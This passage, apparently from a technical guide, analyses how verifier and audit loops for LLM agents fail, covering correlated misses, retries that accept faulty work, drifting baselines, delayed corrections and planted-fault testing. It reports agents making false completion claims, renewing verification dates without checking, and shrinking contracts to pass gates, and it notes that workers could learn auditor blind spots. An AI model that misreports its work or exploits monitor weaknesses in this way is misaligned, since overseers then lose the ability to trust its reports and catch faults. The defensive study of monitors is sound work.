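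Let *m* be the miss rate of a single audit and *n* the number of audits that examine the same unchanged work. If every fault is equally hard to spot and the audits make their mistakes independently, the chance that they all miss a given fault is *m*ⁿ. With *m* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, that is about 0.000006, or six faults in a million.

Now suppose that 20% of faults are always invisible to the auditor, perhaps because they are in a file it never opens, and that it misses each of the others 12.5% of the time. Its miss rate in a single audit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, which is 0.3 again. But the chance that ten audits all miss a fault is

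0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

If a share *b* of faults is invisible to the auditor, and each audit misses the rest at a rate *r*, the chance that a fault survives *n* audits is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*ⁿ. This can't fall below *b*, however many audits the operator runs.

Audits after the second add little. Of 100 faults, the first audit misses 30, including the 20 invisible ones. The second misses those 20 and one or two of the other ten, so it misses about 71% of the faults that reach it.

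*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* works out the general case, in which each fault has its own chance of getting past the auditor. The faults that survive several audits are mostly those with a high chance, so the faults left for each further audit are harder to catch. In the paper's main example, the chances are spread smoothly between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.3. The table uses the paper's formula to compare that example with the two cases above.

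| Audits | All faults equally hard | Difficulty varies smoothly | 20% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 20% |

Even without invisible faults, ten audits in the middle column let through about 3,000 times as many faults as the independence formula predicts. The paper tests its theory only on simulated data, but the measured overlap between models' errors makes it unsafe to assume that the audits err independently.

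A scripted test is the extreme case. It returns the same verdict on the same input every time, so running it a hundred times catches no more faults than running it once.

Running the auditor twice on known faults is an easy way to detect the problem. If the two audits are independent, 9% of the faults should get past both, but in the example with invisible faults, 21% do. Finding out how many faults are truly invisible is much harder. In a simulation in the same paper, five verdicts per fault could barely distinguish an auditor that always missed a tenth of the faults from one that missed those faults 97% of the time. Separating the two took 50 verdicts per fault.

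The effect of repeated audits also depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose an auditor approves a certain faulty file 60% of the time. If one objection is enough to block the file, 11 independent audits will almost certainly block it. If the majority decides, the file passes 75% of the time with 11 audits and 98% of the time with 101. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority of independent checks makes the verdict on an item more consistent but doesn't change which verdict is more likely.

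### What ten continue verdicts should do to belief

The earlier formula for the chance that approved work is faulty extends to several audits. Let *p* be the chance of a fault before any audit, *f* the false-stop rate and *M* the chance that all *n* audits miss a fault. If false stops occur independently, the chance that work with *n* continue verdicts in a row is faulty is

*pM* / (*pM* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ).

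The table uses *p* = 10%, *f* = 5% and the same two auditors with a 30% miss rate.

| Continue verdicts in a row | Chance of a fault, independent misses | Chance of a fault, 20% invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 3.6% |
| 20 | Practically zero | 5.8% |

If audits miss faults independently of one another, ten approvals reduce the chance of a fault to about one in a million. *Odds Law* (2026) states that each independent approval multiplies the odds that the work is sound by (1 − *f*)/*m*, which here is 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2. Ten approvals therefore raise the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 900,000 to 1.

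With the blind spot, work approved ten times is slightly more likely to be faulty than work approved once. After three audits, nearly all the remaining faults are in the blind spot, so further audits catch very few of them. But each audit has a 5% chance of stopping sound work, and ten audits stop 40% of sound cases at least once. Faulty work therefore makes up a growing share of the work that passes every audit. After 32 approvals in a row, the chance of a fault would be back above 10%, where it was before the first audit.

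This reversal depends on false stops being random. If the auditor always stops the same 5% of sound cases, the chance of a fault falls to 2.3% and stays there. In either case, a long streak does not justify the confidence that HIVE's dashboard encouraged by displaying consecutive passes as a sign of good health.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives a harsher example, in which half of the work is sound and the auditor approves, on average, 30% of faulty work and 67% of sound work. The share of sound work among cases that pass every audit peaks at 78.7% after five audits and falls to 62.3% after 20. The formula that treats audits as independent predicts nearly 100%.

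### Retrying until something passes

So far, every audit has examined the same work, and one rejection has been enough to block it. Many loops instead send rejected work back to the worker and audit each new version until one passes, so a single mistaken approval can let a fault through.

Suppose the worker can't do the task and produces a new faulty version every time. If the auditor misses each version independently with probability *m*, the chance that one of *k* versions passes is

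1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

An auditor that misses faulty work 5% of the time has a 40% chance of approving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in 50.

Retries do less harm when the worker has a real chance of success. If each attempt is independently faulty with probability *p*, more retries on the same task make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the faulty share of accepted work. The formula above with *n* = 1 gives that share. With *m* and *f* both at 5%, it is 5% for a task the worker gets right half the time and 84% for one it gets right once in a hundred attempts.

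Retries raise the share of accepted results that are faulty when the worker can do only some of the tasks. Suppose the worker always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and never at the other 20, and the auditor has a 5% chance of approving each faulty result and never rejects a sound one. With one attempt per task, the loop accepts 80 sound results and on average one faulty one. With up to ten attempts, all the retries go to the 20 tasks the worker can't do, so the loop accepts the same 80 sound results and on average about eight faulty ones. The faulty share rises from about 1% to 9%.

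Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that reports of reliability usually leave out the retry limit. They describe two systems with the same worker and auditor, one allowing a single attempt and the other ten. Both would issue the same kind of certificate, although their chances of a false approval are quite different. The formula may also be too optimistic, because a worker that adapts to rejections could learn what the auditor misses, and *m* would then rise with each attempt. The researchers propose measuring this but have not yet collected enough data.

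*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a retry loop can accept many wrong answers. Two small models, Ornith and Gemma, worked on 72 tasks and could try again only if an answer failed a set of public checks. The final tests, run after all attempts had ended, rejected 25 of the 69 accepted answers from Ornith (36%) and 11 of the 62 from Gemma (18%). The public checks never rejected an answer that passed the final tests.

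Those counts imply miss rates of 39% and 16%. If attempts were independent, a model that could never solve a task would pass within three attempts 77% of the time at the first rate and 42% at the second. Successive attempts at one task probably resemble each other, so the true figures could be lower. But as in Xu's video loop, the faulty answers that passed never went back for repair.

The risk also builds up over a long job. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a chain of steps in which each accepted step is wrong with probability *q*. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one wrong step among *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 1%, a chain of 50 steps contains an error 39% of the time. Requiring several checks to agree on each step lowers *q*, but if some wrong steps are easy to approve, it lowers *q* less than it would if the checks were independent.

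### Comparing each state with the last approved one

Gradual drift can get past an auditor that measures every change correctly. Suppose a loop maintains a database in which 2% of the records are wrong, and the error rate rises by 0.8 percentage points every cycle. The auditor raises an alarm if the error rate is more than one percentage point above its reference rate.

An auditor that compares each new state with the last approved one measures a rise of 0.8 points every time and never raises the alarm. After 50 cycles, 42% of the records are wrong. If it compares each state with the original instead, it measures a rise of 1.6 points in the second cycle and raises the alarm.

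In the first case, each approval moves the reference, so the next audit starts from drift the auditor has already accepted. SEAL, the sealed test for game-playing programs, has a similar weakness because each program it accepts becomes the standard for the next comparison. If each comparison allows a loss of *δ*, ten acceptances could in principle add up to a loss of 10*δ*.

Comparing each audit to a fixed reference can also cause false alarms, because the measurements are noisy. If the auditor estimates the error rate from 500 random records, a true rate of 2% will produce a reading above 3% about one time in 20. Over 50 cycles with no drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%. Raising the threshold above 3% reduces false alarms but lets through more small, lasting changes.

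The standard remedy is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small deviations instead of judging each reading separately. Let *x*(*t*) be the reading in cycle *t*, *T* the fixed target and *K* an allowance for ordinary variation. Starting from *S*(0) = 0, the auditor calculates

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *T* − *K*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *H*. Readings near the target pull the sum back towards zero, while a run of slightly high readings pushes it up. The table applies the test to the drifting database, with *T* = 2, *K* = 0.5 and *H* = 3, and leaves out the noise.

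| Cycle | Error rate | Rise since last approval | Rise since the start | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 1.6 (alarm) | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 (alarm) |

The cumulative sum takes one cycle longer than the fixed threshold here, but with samples of 500 records it would raise a false alarm less than once in 600 cycles on average. It also detects a permanent rise of 0.9 points, which would cross the one-point threshold only because of noise. Such a rise adds 0.4 to the sum each cycle, so the alarm goes off in the eighth cycle.

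Some monitors compare recent averages with older ones instead. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that scores search and recommendation results every four hours. One check compares the latest run with the past seven days, and another compares those seven days with the past 30. The longer comparison can detect a decline too slow to trigger an alarm in any single run.

Both of these references still move, however. If the score falls at a steady rate and each day counts equally, the seven-day average sits below the 30-day average by about 11.5 days' worth of decline. A fall of 0.08 points a day therefore produces a gap of about 0.9, just under the system's warning level of 1.0. The score could fall 2.4 points every 30 days without a warning from either check.

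An alarm also has to account for how often the auditor checks. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests ways to detect changes in a model judge from its verdicts on a fixed set of reference items. A common statistical test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. A method designed for continual checking kept false alarms to 3% and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes, depending on the dataset and the kind of drift. Another classical detector also raised few false alarms, but it caught a subtle shift towards leniency, the kind of drift that produces false approvals, in only 8% of streams in one dataset and 40% in the other.

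A fixed reference is useful only if it comes from a period when the system was healthy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a scheduled change. In some dialogues, performance had already collapsed during the early period that supplied the reference, so there was no healthy baseline.

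A fixed reference can also become outdated for good reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the prompts, the model, its tools and its safety rules can all change after deployment, and that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn. The operator then has to move the reference at some point. To avoid letting every "continue" verdict move it, the operator can make this a separate decision, after checking the new state against outside evidence.

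### Corrections that arrive late

Repeated audits also help less if they come after the worker has built on the fault. Singh and Pawar found that checks between the stages of their four-agent chain cut the share of surviving errors from 58.4% to 16.2%, while a check at the end improved on no checking by only 2.3 percentage points. Both arrangements used the same verification tools. Some of the advantage of checking between stages may come from checking more often rather than earlier.

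*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes a different danger, in which late corrections make the error larger. Suppose agents estimate a quantity, and *e*(*t*) is the amount by which their estimate is too high in round *t*. A verifier measures the error, but its correction arrives *d* rounds later. If *c* is the strength of the correction, the error in the simplest version of the model follows

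*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *c* × *e*(*t* − *d*).

With no delay, *c* = 0.8 removes 80% of the error each round. When corrections arrive two rounds late, the agents keep receiving them for an error they have already reduced, so they overshoot. The verifier then detects an error in the other direction, and its next corrections also arrive late. The table starts with an error of 10, which was the same in earlier rounds.

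| Round | *c* = 0.8, no delay | *c* = 0.8, delay of two | *c* = 0.3, delay of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 21.5 | −1.6 |

The error dies away if *c* is positive and below

2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)).

This threshold is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.618 with a delay of two and about 0.285 with a delay of five. Adding auditors can push a loop over the threshold. If two auditors each apply a correction of 0.4 to the same two-round-old error, their combined strength is 0.8, which exceeds 0.618. The loop is therefore unstable, although it would be stable with either auditor alone.

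The paper also reports an experiment in which language-model agents estimated quantities over 22 rounds. A separate program calculated the delayed correction, and the agents were instructed to follow it. With *c* = 0.5 and the longer delay, 58% to 100% of runs overshot the true value in both directions, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 4% with the shorter delay. This shows that agents can pass on a correction that swings back and forth, but because the experiment imposed the equation on them, it doesn't show that ordinary verification follows it.

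The June 2026 version found no such effect when agents debated factual questions and a verifier supplied evidence. The agents' answers varied, but the variation did not grow with the delay. The explanation was that a factual answer can't overshoot the truth, so a debate that reaches the truth should stay there.

A later revision of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* no longer supports that conclusion. It reports that, because of an indexing error in the original program, the supposed delays of zero and one round were both run with no delay, and the supposed delay of six rounds was really five. The tests had found no significant effect, but 15 questions per comparison were too few to rule one out. The revision also gives a mathematical counterexample in which the error never drops below zero but still rises and falls indefinitely, because faulty agents keep adding to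 it.

A September 2026 study compared no delay with a delay of five rounds on 400 factual questions. It could not determine whether delay made the answers more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. The threshold is exact for the equation, but it is still unknown whether delay destabilises factual verification in practice.

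## How can a loop's ability to stop be tested?

The most direct test is to plant a known fault in a loop and count the cycles until the loop stops. This tests the record, the auditor and the enforcement together, so it can reveal failures that a test of the auditor alone would miss.

### Planting a fault in a running copy

The tester first makes a copy of the loop with the same models, instructions, permissions and retry limit, but without the power to send messages, spend money or delete real data. The test then has six steps:

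1. Choose the faults. Past incidents supply some of them. Others should be kinds that have not yet occurred, such as a false line in a summary, a slow decline or an auditor that times out.
2. Write down the correct verdict for every case before running anything. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse a miss later by deciding that the fault was harmless.
3. Prepare a clean twin of each case that differs only in the fault.
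4. Plant the fault where a real one would arise. A false figure in the worker's log passes through the loop's own summaries and memory on its way to the auditor, but one pasted into the auditor's instructions skips them.
5. Run every case for the same maximum number of cycles.
6. Record each verdict, the reason given for it, and the cycle in which the work actually stopped.

The test includes a clean version of each faulty item because an auditor that objects to everything would catch every planted fault. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) gave 64 pairs of functions to GPT-5.5, each pair containing a function with a security flaw and the same function with the flaw repaired. The model called both versions vulnerable in 44% of the pairs. A test that used only the flawed functions would have counted these as successes.

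Step 6 separates the verdict from the halt because a loop can ignore its auditor. If the auditor misses a share *m* of the faults and the surrounding program ignores a share *e* of the stop verdicts, a faulty case continues with probability

*m* + (1 − *m*)*e*.

If the auditor misses a fault with probability *m*, and the loop continues after a caught fault with probability *e*, then the loop fails to stop for a fault with probability *m* + (1 − *m*)*e*. With *m* = 10% and *e* = 20%, that is 28%, but testing the auditor alone would show only the 10% miss rate. The browser agent whose clicking code never read the policy check's decision is the extreme case, with *m* = 0 and *e* = 1.

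An alarm can also fail to reach a person. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which a quiet-hours filter suppressed one alarm, a second program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was working.

The number of cycles a loop runs before halting helps to tell an ordinary miss from a corrupted audit. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults and allows 20 cycles for each. Twelve runs halt in the first cycle, four in the second and one in the third, while three are still going after the twentieth. If every audit had a 60% chance of catching any fault, a run would almost never last 20 cycles, so the three unfinished runs suggest that there is something the auditor can't detect or the loop doesn't enforce. The average of 1.4 cycles for the runs that halted is misleading because it leaves out these three, which matter most.

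### Breaking the rule to see whether the check fires

Wu uses a smaller version of this test, called sabotage validation, on individual checks. The operator breaks the rule that a new check is supposed to guard, confirms that the check fires, and then undoes the change.

This revealed three kinds of dead check. One was the 67 vacuous checks. The audit program looked for each check's code under one name in a settings file, but the code for these checks was under another, so the program ran empty code that could never fail.

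Some other checks searched the system's files for a phrase and found it in their own text. For example, a check that the code calls a safety filter might search for the filter's name. It would still pass after someone deleted the call, because the check itself contains that name.

The third kind was tests whose sample data repeated the programmer's mistake. In one example, 12 tests passed using a heading format the real program never produced, while users received three message windows instead of four.

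Wu's rule applies to new checks, but the 67 were old ones. Older checks also need to be tested by sabotage, and every check needs retesting after a change to the program that runs it. Passing this test proves only that a check detects that particular violation. The ledger check described earlier would have caught one altered amount, yet it approved an empty ledger.

Wu also ran 16 larger scenarios against the system. Ten replayed known incidents, and six probed suspected weak spots. The system passed all 16 only after the first run led the operators to add more checks. By Wu's own assessment, the checks added after the first 15 incidents would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them. Sabotage is well suited to keeping old faults from returning, but it can test only for faults the operator thinks to plant.

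### Planted faults in scientific results

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model checks work written by another company's model. Scripted checks run first, and a failed check blocks the work regardless of the reviewing model's verdict.

For one study, Dong took 74 correct programs from a benchmark of scientific coding problems and built a small research package around each, with input data, a run log, a results file and a short report. Each package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 faulty packages, the files disagreed with one another, for example because the report had two digits swapped. Dong made the other 25, labeled fabrications, by multiplying a result by 1,000 or changing it by 5%, then writing the false value into the log, the results file and the report.

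A script that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 fabrications. It could not detect the fabrications because their sources contained the same false numbers. The model auditor read each package four times, and an objection in any reading counted as a flag. It flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one package, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

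Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations, so the auditor correctly identified the fault in 21 cases. The sample is also small, so even if all 23 flags count as catches, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to 25%.

Running the programs again and comparing the outputs caught 70 of the 74 faults. The comparison missed the other four because it treated two numbers as equal if their absolute difference was tiny. When the correct output was almost zero, even a thousandfold error could fall within this tolerance. An operator who relies on repeating a calculation therefore has to test the comparison too.

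The model auditor also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, but Dong read the objections and found that eight were right. Most of these concerned a sentence saying that the program had used the values in the input file, when the values were written into the code. Only the other four flags were mistakes by the auditor, which lowers the false-stop rate from 16% to 5%.

These errors remained even though every clean package had to pass the scripted checks, reproduce its reported result and regenerate its log exactly before the main test. A trial run had already exposed another defect: no file performed the run that the report described. Testers should therefore read every objection to a supposedly clean case before counting it as a false stop.

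A second study used tables of scientific data, 140 clean and 140 with a planted fault. In an early version, the files were outside the area that the auditor was allowed to examine, so the system told the model that there was nothing to audit. Dong fixed this before taking the final measurements:

| Auditor | Faulty tables flagged | Clean tables flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Script based on the data's documentation | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
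| Model, four readings | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Either one | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The totals hide large differences between faults. The model flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, which the script was built to catch. But it caught a unit error that the script had missed, in which three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres were given an impossible average radius of 1.6 picometres. Testers should report the miss rate for each kind of fault, since an average depends on how many of each kind they planted.

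Dong also tested the auditor on faults that nobody had planted, using 110 model-written programs that had passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. Eight readings by the auditor caught 30.0% of these programs and also flagged 16.0% of 150 correct ones. The tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with the 23 of 25 fabrications, but a high score on planted faults doesn't guarantee a high score on natural ones. Some of the natural faults may have been impossible to judge. Fifty-seven of them escaped the first three groups of auditors, and two model raters concluded that in 44 of these the instructions had not settled what the program should do.

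The auditor's instructions also affect the result. In a test on scientific code, Dong changed only the task description, so that it covered one step instead of the whole problem. The auditor then flagged 36.0% of correct programs, down from 68.7%, and 72.8% of faulty ones, down from 87.7%. A test result therefore applies only to the instructions used in that test, and the operator should repeat the test after editing them.

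Dong worked alone, and models made all the ratings, including the judgement that eight of the 12 objections were right. The studies also scored verdicts but did not measure whether a loop stopped.

### Continue or alarm at every step

Many loops need a verdict while the work is still under way. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor groups of agents. After every step, based only on the run so far, the model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the faulty step and the agent responsible.

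The researchers collected 2,272 recorded runs on coding, maths and research tasks, 1,158 of them sound and 1,114 failed. They labelled each failed run with its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. In many of the failed runs, they planted this error by replacing one step of a successful run and letting the agents carry on from there. The rest failed naturally, and GPT-5.4 proposed and checked the location of the error.

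The researchers kept 332 runs for testing. The table compares their model, AgentForesight-7B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best commercial model they tried. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Result | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs, alarm names the right step | 97 of 163 | 88 of 163 |
| Failed runs, alarm names the wrong step | 28 of 163 | 54 of 163 |
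| Failed runs, no alarm | 38 of 163 (23%) | 21 of 163 (13%) |
| Sound runs, false alarm | 4 of 169 (2.4%) | 73 of 169 (43.2%) |
| Average distance from the right step, when there was an alarm | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Exact-F1 score | 66.44 | 46.56 |

Exact-F1 combines the share of failed runs in which the alarm identified the right step with the share of all alarms that did so. AgentForesight-7B scores far higher on this measure, but it let more failed runs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro continue to the end without an alarm, which is the error that matters most for false approvals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lower miss rate is not clearly an advantage, because it raises an alarm in 43% of sound runs and so will also raise one in many failed runs without detecting the fault.

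The test favours AgentForesight-7B, which was trained on faults planted in the same way as those in the test. Its lead in Exact-F1 was 27 points in maths and 30 in coding, where most or all of the failures were planted, but only 7 points in the research tasks, where most were natural. The research tasks may be harder, but some of the lead probably comes from familiarity with this kind of planted fault.

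The sound runs were also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed successful runs with failed tool calls or steps that didn't fit the plan. In ordinary work, an agent makes some mistakes that it notices and corrects. Three of the model's four false alarms came from runs with corrected mistakes, so it might raise more false alarms in everyday use.

The researchers also report a test on failed runs from Who&When, an existing benchmark. AgentForesight-7B identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. However, these percentages match 15 of 26 runs for AgentForesight-7B and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1, so each model may have been scored only on runs where it raised an alarm. If so, runs without an alarm did not lower a model's score, and the two scores are not comparable.

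All the runs were recordings, so an alarm didn't stop any of them. The experiment measures how well an auditor times its verdicts but can't show what agents would do after an interruption.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A planted-fault test that counts only verdicts can overrate an auditor, because the auditor may stop faulty work over a problem that doesn't exist.

Hu and colleagues studied this in models that look for security flaws in code. Each model had to fill in a structured record of the variables it considered, the operations on them in order, the state after each operation, and its conclusion. The researchers' system, VERA, then checked the record against the code in eight stages, most of them scripted. In one case, a model recorded that a variable pointed to nothing and that the next step used it, yet concluded that the code was free of this type of error.

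Correct verdicts came with faulty records about as often as incorrect ones did. VERA found errors in the recorded state changes for 39% of correct verdicts and 39% of incorrect ones, and a mismatch between the record and the verdict for 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones. Some errors may be slips in filling in a demanding form, since a model can take an operation into account without recording it. Even so, a correct verdict was weak evidence that the record behind it was sound.

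The researchers tested VERA itself by planting errors in the records in 13 ways, such as deleting a step or reversing the verdict. Three of the scripted stages caught every error meant for them, but this result is less impressive because each script looks for almost exactly the kind of damage the researchers had planted. The stage that checks for omitted or invented variables and operations caught 53% to 68%, depending on the type of security flaw. The stage that looks for unsupported assumptions relies on a model, and its results ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

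Hu and colleagues also report that an ordinary model judge missed 86.8% of the cases in which VERA found an error. That figure assumes VERA's findings are correct. The judge also read free-form explanations instead of the structured records, so the same errors may not have been present. The figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's agreement table, which implies a miss rate of at most 59% to 78%, depending on the judge.

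Scoring the auditor's reason as well as its verdict is still sensible, and it is simple because the tester knows what the planted fault is and can check whether the auditor's finding describes it. In Dong's study of data tables, this check reduced the model's successes from 65 to 61.

### How much can a perfect score prove?

An auditor that catches every planted fault in a test may still miss faults at other times. If its true miss rate is *m*, it will catch all the faults in *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. An auditor with a 10% miss rate would therefore have a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20 cases.

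A confidence bound shows how high the miss rate could reasonably be. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for error counts of zero, because the common textbook formula would then give a range of no width at all, as if the test had proved perfection. When there are no misses in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

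Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks accepted none of 209 damaged files, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on their miss rate. An auditor that truly missed 1.8% of damaged files would catch all 209 only about 2% of the time, if the cases were independent. The table also shows a one-sided bound, which is slightly lower because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end instead of about 2.5%.

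| Planted faults, none missed | Upper bound, Wilson | Upper bound, exact one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 209 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 381 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The Wilson bound falls below 1% after about 380 faults without a miss. The same formula applies to false stops, with clean cases in place of faulty ones. The tester should choose the method and the number of cases in advance, because ending the test as soon as the result looks good makes the bound too low.

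The formula also assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful because most of the 209 files came from the same three edits. Counting each of the 57 loops once raises the bound from 1.8% to 6.3%.

*A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (2026), a study of a verifier for debugging agents, shows how to report a small test. The verifier made no false admissions among 20 components, but the paper claims only that the rate of false admissions has an upper bound of 13.9%, which it compares with a limit of 20% fixed beforehand. It also gives a lower figure of 5.4%, from counting 54 combinations of components and test conditions, but treats this as descriptive only. Four of the original 24 components never produced enough evidence for a judgement, and the paper reports them as abstentions.

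However large the test, its bound applies only to the kinds of fault in it. The 1.8% bound did not prevent a miss rate of 23.3% when Bhardwaj and colleagues tried new kinds of edit on the same checks. If the faults in real use fall into several kinds, the overall miss rate is

*s*₁*m*₁ + *s*₂*m*₂ + …,

where each *s* is the share of faults of that kind and each *m* is the auditor's miss rate for it. Suppose 90% of real faults resemble the planted ones and the auditor misses 1% of those, while the other 10% are of a kind it never catches. Its overall miss rate is 10.9%, and planting another thousand faults of the familiar kind would not reveal the problem. Adding a few faults of a new kind would be more informative, particularly if someone who has not seen the auditor's code or instructions chooses them.

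## Which safeguards lower the rate of false approvals, and what do they cost?

Once a test has shown which faults get past an audit loop, the operator can add a safeguard against them. Each safeguard below addresses a different cause of false approvals, but each also blocks some sound work, adds time or requires human attention.

### Requiring evidence before a claim counts

An agent that reports "training finished" may not have produced a trained model. A loop can refuse to count such a claim until a program has found evidence for it. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a loop of this kind for machine-learning experiments. It relies on MLflow, a widely used program that records each experiment's status, measurements and output files. The loop has two gates:

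1. Before the work starts, the agent submits a contract that names the experiment's record in MLflow, the measurements it will report and the files it will produce. Three agents must approve the contract, and placeholders are grounds for rejection.
2. After the work ends, a script looks up the record. It checks that the experiment finished, that every promised file exists and, if the contract requires it, that the measurements fall within an agreed range.

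Chen ran eight tasks once under each of three designs, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

| Design | False claims, as reported | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to reflect and self-criticise, no gates | 8 of 8 | 24 minutes |
| Gate after the work only | 2 of 8 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 | 26 minutes |

The 25% in the middle row comes from two claims that, by Chen's description, the gate rejected, so it is not a rate of false approvals. In one case, the agent had written "to be generated" in place of the record's name, so the script found nothing. In the other, the contract specified eight measurements and the experiment recorded five. Both tasks wasted computing time. The gate after the work may be enough to prevent false approvals of this kind, while the gate before it saves time by catching bad contracts early.

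The 100% and the 0% are also partly due to the study's design. Without gates, the agents did not have to record anything in MLflow, but Chen counted a claim as false if the record was missing, even if the agent had done the work. With both gates, Chen scored the results using much the same queries as the final gate, so a claim that passed the gate was almost certain to pass the scoring.

A worker can also satisfy a contract by promising less. Under the full design, the task with eight measurements passed after the system cut its contract to the five the code could produce. The agent's own code writes the measurements into MLflow, so a false figure would pass if it fell within the agreed range.

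The two gates added about 8% to the running time, though a difference of two minutes in a single run is weak evidence. The figure excludes the time a person spends dealing with a blocked task. One task was blocked, an export of visualisations whose contract contained placeholders. Chen counts this as a correct block, but according to the task-by-task results, the design with one gate had completed the same task with valid evidence, so an operator who wanted the export might call it a false stop.

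*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to coding agents on a larger scale. Work can move to "tested", "reviewed" or "done" only if a script finds evidence that belongs to the current version of the code, so a test result stops counting when the code changes. This prevents the failure seen in Failure-First, where agents renewed a "last verified" date without running a new query.

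The researchers planted faults in 1,800 runs under each design. They counted how often a fault led the loop to produce finished work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

| Design | Faulty work that got through |
|---|---|
| Plain loop with a computing budget | 31 of 1,800 (1.7%) |
| Loop with a reviewer whose verdict was only advice | 14 of 1,800 (0.8%) |
| Loop that enforced the review | 2 of 1,800 (0.1%) |

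In a preregistered comparison, the plain loop and the enforced one differed by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The comparison with the advisory reviewer is more useful to an operator, because it suggests that much of the protection comes from enforcement. According to the Proof-or-Stop project's own page, model use costs nearly the same for these two designs.

These counts include only faulty work that was approved, so a loop that never finished anything would score zero. The 1,800 runs came from only 24 tasks and one family of models, so the evidence is less varied than it might seem from the number of runs.

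### A scripted check that no model may overrule

A confident report can sway a model judge but not a script that never reads it. A loop can therefore require both a script and a model to approve the work. Let *m*₁ and *f*₁ be the script's miss rate and false-stop rate, and *m*₂ and *f*₂ the model's. Then

P(both approve | faulty) ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂),

P(at least one stops | sound) ≥ max(*f*₁, *f*₂).

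When two checks must both approve, a faulty case gets through only if each check approves it, so the combined miss rate can't be higher than that of the better check. Sound work is blocked if either check stops it, so the rate of false stops can't be lower than that of the stricter check. Both limits hold even if the two checks' mistakes aren't independent.

In Dong's study of data tables, adding the model to the script reduced the number of faulty tables missed from 48 to 28 out of 140, but raised the number of false stops from zero to four.

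The guarantee no longer holds if the model is allowed to override a rejection by the script. Work then passes whenever the model approves it, so the miss rate is at least *m*₂. The guarantee also assumes that adding the script doesn't change the model's verdicts. A model that reads "all scripted checks passed" may check the work less carefully, as other models did when they received false assurances about code.

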